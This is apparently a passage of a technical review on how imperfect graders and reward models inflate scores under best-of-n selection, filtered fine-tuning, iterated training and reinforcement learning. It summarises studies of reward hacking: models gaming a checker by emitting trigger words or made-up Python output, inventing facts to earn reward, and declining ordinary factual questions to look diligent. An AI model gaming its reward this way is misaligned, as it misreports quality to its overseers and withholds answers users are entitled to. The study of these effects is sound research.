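
Judge A's average climbs steadily, while the human average rises slightly and then falls. The fall could easily be chance on a single prompt, but if it persists across hundreds, it is evidence that the filter has started to do harm.

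Tied answers should share their combined weight equally; otherwise, as Shah and Li warn, their order in the file decides which one wins. The binomial coefficients become enormous for large pools, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent product of small fractions that avoids computing them. The estimate is noisiest when n is close to N, because it depends on only a few answers per prompt. Error bars should come from variation between prompts, since answers in the same pool are not separate experiments.

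### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers usually plot these curves against KL divergence instead of n. KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original. It is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution.

For best-of-n, this gives a simple formula if no two outputs have the same score. Place every possible output on a scale from 0 to 1 according to its rank under the grader. An output at position u becomes n × u^(n−1) times likelier after selection. The average logarithm of that factor among the winners is

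KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 4.55 for 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that these values are only upper bounds, though many papers treat the formula as exact. The true divergence is smaller when the model often generates the same answer more than once. For example, if a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, each with probability one half, best-of-16 almost always returns the higher-scoring one. This makes that answer about twice as likely, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69, rather than 1.84.

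Under this formula, large pools add little because m_n grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, which itself grows roughly as the logarithm of n. Going from 16 to 256 candidates requires 16 times as much sampling but raises m_n by only 60%.

### When true quality falls

In the Gaussian model the true gain keeps growing with n, however slowly. Real graders can do worse than this for several reasons.

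The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that a bug adds 50 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of its quality. With 16 candidates per prompt, the bug affects the selection less than 2% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, at least one has the bonus 63% of the time, and that answer wins even if it is mediocre. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base model, even with a penalty on KL divergence. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which their theory predicts no such failure, but they warn that future reward signals may have heavy-tailed errors.

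Heavy-tailed errors alone can eliminate the gain in quality, but they can't make the winners worse on average than the pool, because as long as the errors are independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely to win as a worse one. Selection lowers average quality only if the overrated answers also tend to be bad, as in the earlier three-answer example, where the answer with the spurious feature was also the worst.

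Reward models are especially prone to such errors on outputs unlike their training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer was better. It learns to score longer answers higher, which works for answers of ordinary length. But a large pool contains answers far longer than any in the training data, and the reward model ranks them first even when the extra length doesn't make them better.

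A recent experiment supports this explanation. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, used a reward model to choose among them, and checked whether the chosen ones were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a small network to recognise typical answers and lowered the reward of unusual ones. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. On the hard reasoning tasks, the penalty prevented only part of the fall, perhaps because the network had learned what was typical from GSM8K alone.

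Quality can start to fall at pool sizes that developers use. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which quality declined beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the reward model's training labels were wrong. In the paper's own experiments, quality declined beyond 32 candidates when the reward model had little training data. The paper's standard reward models had rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with a stronger reference model. In the Gaussian model, with correlations that low, more than 80% of the measured gain would not be real improvement, even before quality starts to fall.

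If quality does fall as n grows, the best n is where it peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold and argue that quality can change direction at most once as n grows. Their argument needs a further condition, that average quality also changes direction at most once as the grader's score increases. If that holds, a developer can find the threshold by a simple search on a small labelled sample. If a grader is wrong about most of its highest-scoring 10% of outputs but right about the top 0.1%, quality would rise, fall and rise again as n grows. Computing the whole curve with the pool estimator is therefore safer than stopping at the first dip.

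### Scaling laws for the rise and fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure the rise and fall of true quality. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. A small model then selected the answer it scored highest out of n, and the gold model scored that answer.

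They describe the gold score with a two-parameter formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

R is the improvement over the original model. The α term makes quality rise at first, and the β term eventually makes it fall. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is an improvement of 1 at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. The improvement would return to zero at a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million candidates.

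Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They could not find an equally good formula for the small reward model's own score. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, d × (α − β × log d). Reinforcement learning also produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in score, so we can't use KL divergence to tell which of two methods has optimised harder.

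Gao and colleagues link the two terms to the two kinds of failure. The α term is smaller than the slope of the small reward model's score, and they interpret the difference as the ordinary inflation predicted by the Gaussian model. They attribute most of the β term to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. Larger reward models had smaller β, so quality held up better under selection. The gap between the two scores was almost the same whether the model that generated the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

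Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models and up to 12,500 candidates, including when 25% of the training labels were wrong. But in both studies the gold model is another reward model, so the curves do not show any errors it shares with human annotators or any features of good writing it misses.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data used to train the reward model. More data helped, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

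√min(log M, K)

The argument for this law uses the same mathematics as m_n. It puts two limits on the gain in average quality, and the lower one applies. First, if the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a selection method that moves the outputs by a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect grader. Second, in their simplified model, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, so the grader can do no better than pick the best of those, and the largest of 2M normal draws grows as the square root of the logarithm of 2M.

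To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained graders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For each grader, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates, averaged over 128 new prompts. They then fitted several curves to these peaks and measured the fit by R², the share of variation that a curve explains.

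| Grader and labels | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, clean labels | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4 billion parameters, clean labels | 0.970–0.972 across both selection methods | 0.963 with soft selection |

Soft selection weights all the answers by their reward instead of keeping only the best. For the smallest grader with clean labels, a straight line in M had an R² of only 0.571, and the square root of M had 0.803, so returns from extra comparisons clearly diminish steeply. The square root of log M and plain log M fit this grader almost equally well, and the small difference between them reverses with noisy labels. For the two larger graders, the paper's statistical tests show that the square root of log M fits better when the labels are clean.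 With noisy labels and soft selection, the test for the 1.7-billion-parameter grader finds no significant difference between the two curves.

This experiment tests the part of the law that concerns M. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest point of each curve, so their fits describe how high quality can get before it levels off or falls, but not the shape of the fall, which Gao and colleagues measured. The training data grew by adding prompts, which also made it more varied, so 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts might help much less.

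The law implies that more comparisons justify a larger n, but the gain is small. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in step with log M. Since best-of-n's divergence grows as log n, n can grow roughly in proportion to M. The right starting n depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, which the law doesn't specify. A developer still has to find that starting n by scoring a sample of winners with an evaluator that doesn't share the filter grader's errors.

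## What fine-tuning and repeated rounds do to the grader's errors

Best-of-n selection inflates the scores of the answers a developer keeps. Fine-tuning on those answers carries part of the inflation over to the model's answers on prompts that weren't used in filtering. How much carries over depends on whether the grader's errors are tied to patterns in the text. When the developer repeats the cycle, some errors disappear and others become more common in the model's output.

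### Which errors a model can learn

Fine-tuning makes a feature more likely when it is more common in the training answers than in what the model already writes. The grader's random errors don't make any feature more common in the training answers, and they cancel out over thousands of examples. Their only effect is that the model learns less than it would with a perfect filter, because they let some mediocre answers into the training data.

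When the grader's errors are systematic, the model can learn the features that the grader overrates. The inflation from one feature is the grader's bonus for it multiplied by the increase in its frequency. If headings go from 20% of the original model's answers to 90% of the fine-tuned model's, judge A's half-point bonus raises the average score by 0.35 points.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with reinforcement learning. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and introduced one kind of error at a time into an otherwise exact checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed final performance. The result was similar when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models stopped using that format and kept learning.

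Wrongly accepted answers did lasting harm if the model could learn to produce them. One checker accepted any answer close to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and the models stopped improving because close answers already earned full reward. Another checker accepted any output that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly" as the word, accuracy levelled off at 64%, and with "python" it fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% with an exact checker. The models trained on "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output, which ruined the arithmetic.

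The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A better predictor was how often the trigger appeared in the untrained model's outputs, multiplied by how much it raised their chance of acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, similarly concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But even random errors can make training fail if there are enough of them. In one study it covers, a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

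Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps searching for rewarded outputs throughout training. A model trained on filtered data learns only from outputs it sampled before the round began. The same failures are possible but probably take longer to develop.

### Graders that accept or reject

For graders that only accept or reject, two numbers replace the Gaussian formulas for best-of-n. Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its sampled answers that are correct, and let e be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Suppose for now that the grader accepts every correct answer. Of all the samples, a share a is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − a)e is wrong and accepted, so

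false share of accepted answers = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

If half the answers are correct (a = 0.5) and the grader accepts a tenth of the wrong ones (e = 0.1), 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. With the same grader and a = 0.05, 66% are wrong, because there are now 19 wrong answers for every right one. A filter can therefore produce mostly correct data on easy prompts and mostly wrong data on hard ones. The share of wrong answers rises further if the grader also rejects some correct ones. Rejecting half of the correct answers raises the 9% to 17%.

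Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much a given share of incorrect training examples harms the model. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems and varied how many were correct.

| Correct share of the training solutions | Gain on held-out problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
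| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the correct share, so the wrong solutions contributed little. Withholding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem, while keeping the training set the same size, changed the result by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong solutions lowered it by 1.58 points. A strict filter is therefore better, even if it rejects many correct solutions, as long as the pool is large enough to fill the training set.

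These wrong programs were ordinary failures and probably had no common feature for the model to learn. Wrong answers that pass the grader for a shared reason could do more harm than just wasting training examples, as the word "python" did.

### Repeating the cycle with a fixed filter

Suppose that after each round of expert iteration, the model produces exactly the mix of right and wrong answers that the grader accepted. If the model starts with an accuracy of 5% and the grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1, then 34% of the answers accepted in the first round are correct, so the new model's accuracy is 34%. Its accuracy after later rounds depends on why the grader accepted the wrong answers.

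If each false positive occurs by chance, independently of earlier ones, the grader again accepts only a tenth of the wrong answers. The ratio of right to wrong answers therefore improves tenfold every round, from 1:19 to 10:19, then 100:19, then 1,000:19. Accuracy rises from 5% to 34%, then 84%, then 98%. This happens when a model guesses blindly at multiple-choice questions, as long as it guesses afresh each time.

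Alternatively, the same wrong answers always pass, for example because a test suite never checks for a certain bug. After one round, every answer the model writes is either correct or wrong in a way that the grader misses. The grader passes 100% of them, so more rounds change nothing and accuracy stays at 34%.

Most pipelines probably have both kinds of false positive. In the last two columns of the table, 1% of the original outputs contain an error that the grader always misses, and the other false positives are accidents. The overall false-positive rate still starts at 0.1.

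| Round | Accidents only: accuracy | Accidents only: pass rate | Same errors always pass: accuracy | Same errors always pass: pass rate | Mixed: accuracy | Mixed: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 34% | 41% | 34% | 100% | 34% | 47% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% | 34% | 100% | 74% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 34% | 100% | 82% | 99% |

In the mixed case, accuracy can't rise above 83%. The filter never changes the ratio of correct answers to wrong answers that always pass, which here is 5 to 1. If s is the share of the original outputs that are wrong but always pass, then

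highest possible accuracy = a / (a + s)

After three rounds, the error that began in 1% of outputs appears in about 16%. A better starting model raises the ceiling, which is 98% with a = 0.5 and the same s.

The three pipelines start with the same accuracy, pass rate and false-positive rate, so a developer can't tell them apart by measuring the grader once. The developer can learn more by collecting wrong answers that the grader passed in each of the first two rounds and checking whether they are wrong in the same way.

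When all the false positives are accidental, the pass rate understates the improvement. It rises by 84 points while accuracy rises by 93, because accidental passes inflate the original model's score more than the final model's. Repeated filtering exaggerates a gain only when the model can reproduce the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

Repeated rounds compound similarly when the grader gives scores. Suppose the trained model perfectly imitates the selected answers, the grader is fixed and always gives the same text the same score, and there are no ties. Two rounds of best-of-16 then give the same distribution as one round of best-of-256, and three rounds give the same distribution as best-of-4,096. A developer who never samples more than 16 answers per prompt in a round can therefore still end up far along the curves on which true quality falls as selection increases.

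### How real loops differ from the example

The example makes four assumptions that real pipelines violate: perfect imitation, a grader that accepts every correct answer, a constant false-positive rate and equally hard prompts.

In practice, imitation is far from perfect. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete small video games, kept the projects that launched without an error, and retrained the model on them. Launching is easy to check reliably, so perfect imitation would have brought the launch rate close to 100% after one round. On types of game absent from the training data, the launch rate started at 8.8% and rose to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. When they replaced the filter with a lenient one that accepted 887 of 888 projects, the launch rate was 8.6% after one round of training.

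The launch test both filtered the training data and served as the main measure of success, so the paper also used a judge that had no part in training. According to this judge, the number of projects that launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. The improvement is real, but this number grew slightly less than threefold while the launch rate grew almost fivefold, presumably because the filter never checked the brief.

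The false-positive rate can also change as the model improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check Qwen models' solutions to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model, whose mistakes were more convincing. If accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the false-positive rate rose from 12% to 55%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from 11% to 6%. If the false-positive rate stayed at 12%, that share would fall to 1%.

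Differences between prompts matter even more. An average accuracy of 5% could mean that the model solves one problem in 20 every time and never solves the rest. Every answer the filter accepts for the unsolved problems is then a false positive. Accuracy can rise only if what the model learns from the solved problems carries over to the others.

Some evidence suggests that real errors persist as the always-pass case describes. Rajput and colleagues also ran a loop in which a stronger model replaced the answers that the checker rejected, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the replacements. Wrong answers that the checker missed went to users and never led to a correction. By the checker's scores, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run and the training made the model worse, so it doesn't test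 the ceiling. However, a developer who relied on the checker wouldn't have noticed the decline.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification Mirage* that errors persisted even without fine-tuning. Six models answered questions about medical images, checked their answers, and revised them over five turns using their own feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and the models corrected at most 6%. All six were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that filters its own training data is therefore likely to keep approving the same mistakes.

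*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model supplies its own reward, the influence of a poor starting point fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The reward in the proof is the probability the model assigns to an answer. So the theorem shows that the model will become more consistent and confident, which can happen whether or not its answers are right.

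### Answers found only after many attempts

Developers often handle hard prompts by sampling until something passes. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove that the answers this adds become less trustworthy as the number of attempts grows. Their theorem concerns prompts on which exactly one of N attempts passed. It assumes a constant false-positive rate, no false rejections, and a uniform prior, which means that every possible accuracy on the prompt was equally plausible beforehand. A single pass in many attempts suggests that the model's accuracy on that prompt is low, and low accuracy means a high false share. Their formula simplifies to

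expected false share = eN / (1 + eN)

With e = 0.1, this gives 17% for two attempts, 29% for four, 44% for eight and 62% for 16. These figures apply to the prompts that extra sampling adds. Prompts on which most attempts pass stay as clean as before.

To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem in a set, and used a program to compare the final answers with a key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Three mathematicians with doctorates then split 100 passing solutions from each group among themselves and checked them without knowing which group each came from. Two language-model judges checked 1,000 from each group.

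| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to the mathematicians | Wrong, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the one between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. The program checked only final answers, so most of these false positives are presumably correct answers with faulty reasoning. Anyone who cares only about final answers would count far fewer of them as errors.

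The judges' false-positive figures show the same trend as the mathematicians' but are lower, roughly half as high for the DeepSeek judge and about a quarter as high for the Qwen2.5 judge. Both judges are built on Qwen models, as is the model that wrote the solutions, so shared errors may explain part of the gap. A developer who audited this filter with either judge would have concluded that the training data was much cleaner than it was.

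The effect on the trained models is less clear. Rao and colleagues trained on pairs of passing and failing solutions, which differs slightly from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. With 16 attempts per problem, a Llama model's average accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. This fits the theory, but the change is small. In the main comparison, the Llama model did slightly worse with 16 attempts than with two (20.7% against 21.7%), while Qwen3-4B did slightly better (57.8% against 56.7%).

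They also replaced the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the training problems. With 16 attempts, the loop found a solution that matched the false key in 28% of cases, compared with 4% for two attempts. But after four rounds, the model trained with 16 attempts was still more accurate, at 19.1% against 12.7%. Rao and colleagues suggest that two attempts produced too few usable examples. Making fewer attempts keeps out false positives but also removes many of the hard problems the model most needs to practise.

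Their own method is meant to avoid this trade-off. It samples two solutions, and if both fail, it shows the model a failed solution and the correct answer and asks for a corrected version. It then removes the final answer and keeps the correction only if the model can reach the answer again from the reasoning alone. The method took about a fifth as long as making 16 attempts and gave similar or slightly better accuracy.

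### Selection and reinforcement learning with the same reward model

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of selection with training for graders that give scores. Economists use "rent" for income that a firm gains without producing anything of value, and the paper uses it for reward that doesn't reflect true quality.

Wang and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a reference reward, the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which also stood in for true quality. They then optimised two small language models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, against these small reward models. One method was best-of-n with up to 256 samples and no training. The other was reinforcement learning for 600 steps, with a penalty on KL divergence. To summarise the results they define a capture index:

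capture index = 1 − (gain in reference reward / gain in the small reward model's score)

An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and anything above 1 means quality fell. In the judge A example, where 0.4 of the reported 1.0 points was real, the index is 0.6. Wang and colleagues first put both rewards on a common scale, on which the Gaussian model predicts an index of about 1 − r for selection. For these reward models that is 0.29, close to what they measured.

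| Language model | Reward model | Selection, at KL divergence 4 | Reinforcement learning, at KL divergence 4 | Reinforcement learning, after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

By the end of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in the small reward model's score did not appear in the reference reward. The reference reward levelled off instead of falling, while the small reward model's score kept rising. In one run with a Qwen model and a Qwen reward model, the index grew from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, so the gains were nearly all real early on but nearly all inflation later.

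Reinforcement learning wasn't clearly worse than selection at the same KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues found that KL is unreliable for comparing methods. The methods differed more in how far they moved the model from its starting point. The models trained with reinforcement learning finished at KL divergences of 112 to 261, while best-of-256 can't exceed about 4.5. Repeated best-of-16 with perfect imitation adds at most 2.8 per round, so it would need about 40 rounds to reach 112.

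The two methods also exploited different errors. To measure the effect of formatting, Wang and colleagues used a program to strip headings, bullets and similar markup from the answers and scored them again. For the Qwen model with the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain at the end of training. At step 100 its share was −20%, meaning that formatting then raised the reference reward more than the small reward model's score. Selecting among the original model's answers added no unbacked gain from formatting, even with 256 samples. The reward model's bias toward formatting inflated scores only when the language model learned to exploit it. Under the Llama reward model, formatting never accounted for more than 4% of the unbacked gain.

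Formatting and other simple features explained less than a third of the unbacked gain, and some of the rest came from what the answers claimed. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained with it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Models trained with it invented facts much less often, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

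Agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion didn't become more common under either reward model. Both scored answers about the same whether or not they followed the suggestion, although the reference reward scored those that followed it much lower. Filtering makes a fault more common when the grader scores it higher, but leaves it roughly as common as before when the grader can't detect it.

More training data for the reward model reduced the problem. With 64 candidates, the average index for selection fell from 0.42 with 5,000 preference pairs to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. Using a reward model from the language model's own family made little difference. All the models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the experiment didn't include fine-tuning on the selected answers. One round of such fine-tuning should give results close to those for selection, but the experiment doesn't show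 how many rounds it takes before learned tricks such as formatting appear.

### Retraining the grader between rounds

A fixed filter makes the same errors every round. The alternative is to collect new preferences on the latest model's outputs each round, retrain the reward model on them, and optimise against the new version. This targets the errors that matter most, because the latest outputs contain the false positives the model has just learned to produce.

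In the always-pass example, a fixed filter left accuracy at 34%. If retraining taught the grader to reject half of the remaining false positives in each later round, accuracy would rise from 34% to 51%, then 68%, then 81%. These figures assume that retraining creates no new errors.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this process over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model labelled them, and a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters trained on the labels.

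The gap between the reward model's score and the stand-in's score shrank from round to round. In the first round, the stand-in's score dropped below zero once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. In later rounds, which used new reward models, it stayed positive at that distance. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four.

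The way the developer carried information from one round to the next made a large difference. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best, ahead of using only the newest preferences or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the old and new reward models gave no clear advantage over using the newest one alone, though combinations of reward models improved with the larger size.

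Wolf and colleagues found it safest to start each round from the original fine-tuned language model. When they continued from the latest model instead, a bad first round was hard to undo, and the average score from the stand-in stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Developers who train on filtered data can take the same precaution. Zhou and colleagues restarted from the base model in every round, as did STaR. Restarting discards habits stored in the weights, but the developer also has to filter the old training examples again with the new grader, or the same habits will return through the data.

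Retraining also makes progress harder to measure, because a 7 from the fourth reward model may not mean the same as a 7 from the first. Comparing rounds requires one fixed evaluator. Retraining helps only where the new labels are better than the old grader's judgments. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the stand-in both labelled the preferences and measured the final quality, so any error it made could pass into every new reward model without showing up in the results. A team has the same problem if it uses one language-model judge both to label each round's preferences and to report the final score.

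## How large the inflation has been in real pipelines

Few studies have measured inflation in complete pipelines, and most of them lack human ratings for some of the models they compare. The real share of a gain therefore has to be estimated mainly from how much of it remains when other graders score the models. The best evidence covers machine translation, toxicity filtering, search, chat models and coding agents. Depending on the study, the grader filtered the training data, wrote it, picked the final outputs or chose the tasks a model trained on.

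### Filtering translation data

Pombal and colleagues ran the most direct test of a filter. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose language model, on 80,000 example translations selected from a pool of 10 million. They did this four times, selecting once at random and once with each of three neural-network metrics (CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX). The versions used for filtering score a translation without a reference translation.

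The table shows how the four models scored on translation from English into Chinese. Two of the metrics, BLEURT and BLEU, were not used for filtering. BLEURT is another neural metric, and BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference.

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 59.71 | 21.70 |
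| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 62.73 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 59.05 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 61.87 | 23.07 |

Each metric scores the model trained on its own picks highest, but the advantage is small. On CometKiwi, the model trained on CometKiwi's picks gained 5.2 points over random sampling, and the model trained on MetricX's picks gained 4.3, or 83% as much. The best rival filter achieved 82% of the gain of the metric's own filter on xCOMET and 90% on MetricX. The filters' picks overlapped by about 3% at most, so the models didn't improve by learning from the same data. Pombal and colleagues used nine metrics, and 25 of the 27 comparisons with random sampling showed an improvement.

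Most of the gain was therefore probably real, with perhaps a tenth to a fifth of it specific to the metric used for filtering. That fraction may overstate the inflation if a metric's own filter really was the better one, or understate it if all the neural metrics share errors. Nobody collected human ratings for these models. The best independent evidence that the gain was real comes from BLEU, which rose by 1.4 to 4.5 points even though it correlates only weakly with the three filter metrics.

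The bias was also clearest from English to Chinese. In the other three directions, a metric didn't always give its highest score to the model trained on data it had filtered, and some of the filters did harm. From English to German, filtering with xCOMET raised the xCOMET score from the random baseline's 61.2 to 63.0, but BLEU fell from 21.0 to 16.2, CometKiwi fell from 65.8 to 59.2, and MetricX's error score rose from 6.7 to 10.1. A developer who looked only at xCOMET would have reported an improvement, though the model was probably worse than the baseline. Trying other filters would have revealed the problem, since the models from the two rival filters scored about 69 and 70 on xCOMET.

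In German-to-English translation, the models trained on data filtered by xCOMET and MetricX each scored below the baseline on the same metric that had filtered their data. CometKiwi was the only filter that improved scores on all nine metrics in all four translation directions.

### Toxicity filtering and human ratings

An older study did collect human ratings of models trained on filtered data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on a large collection of web text and on three filtered versions of it. They filtered the text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They chose it because it most closely matched the standard benchmark for toxic output, which used the same classifier.

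The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The benchmark draws 25 continuations of each prompt and records whether the classifier flags at least one as toxic. The classifier did so for 44% of non-toxic prompts with the model trained on unfiltered data, and for 17% with the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

The improvement was real, since human ratings of toxicity fell roughly in line with the classifier's scores across all the methods in the study. In a smaller test that used tweets as prompts, the strictest filter cut the average human toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in White-aligned English. With only 100 samples per setting, the drop for White-aligned English could be chance. The classifier still flagged the filtered model more often on the African-American English prompts (22% of the time) than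 on the White-aligned ones (14%), but the human raters found no such gap.

That difference points to a systematic error in the classifier, which mattered more as the filtering became stricter. After strong interventions, when the classifier scored an output as very likely toxic, human raters usually judged it harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Any further drop in the classifier's score might have come only from the model avoiding certain subjects.

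The filter's mistakes also harmed the model in ways the toxicity score couldn't measure. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made the model worse at predicting text in general, and that the damage was greatest for text by or about marginalised groups. With the strictest filter, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50% to 35%. The reduction in toxicity was real, but it was a poor guide to the model's overall quality.

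### Choosing the outputs themselves

To measure direct interference, Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. It wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and a metric chose among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest next word at every step. These are results for English to Chinese:

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | BLEU |
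|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 39.14 |

Scores on COMET, a neural metric that uses a reference, and BLEURT each rise by more than a point when that metric is used for selection, and fall slightly when the other is used. BLEU falls by four to five points in both cases, although all three training filters had raised it in the same translation direction.

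The fall in BLEU doesn't prove the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. The CometKiwi score rose slightly, but CometKiwi was trained on similar data to COMET. Human judgments are more informative. Pombal and colleagues cite research suggesting that, without interference, people would prefer a system with a COMET lead this large more than 90% of the time. At WMT24, a translation competition, a Tower-v2 system that decoded with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to the human judges.

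Scores from language-model judges were inflated too. When Prometheus 2, a small open judge model, chose the translations from Chinese into English, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

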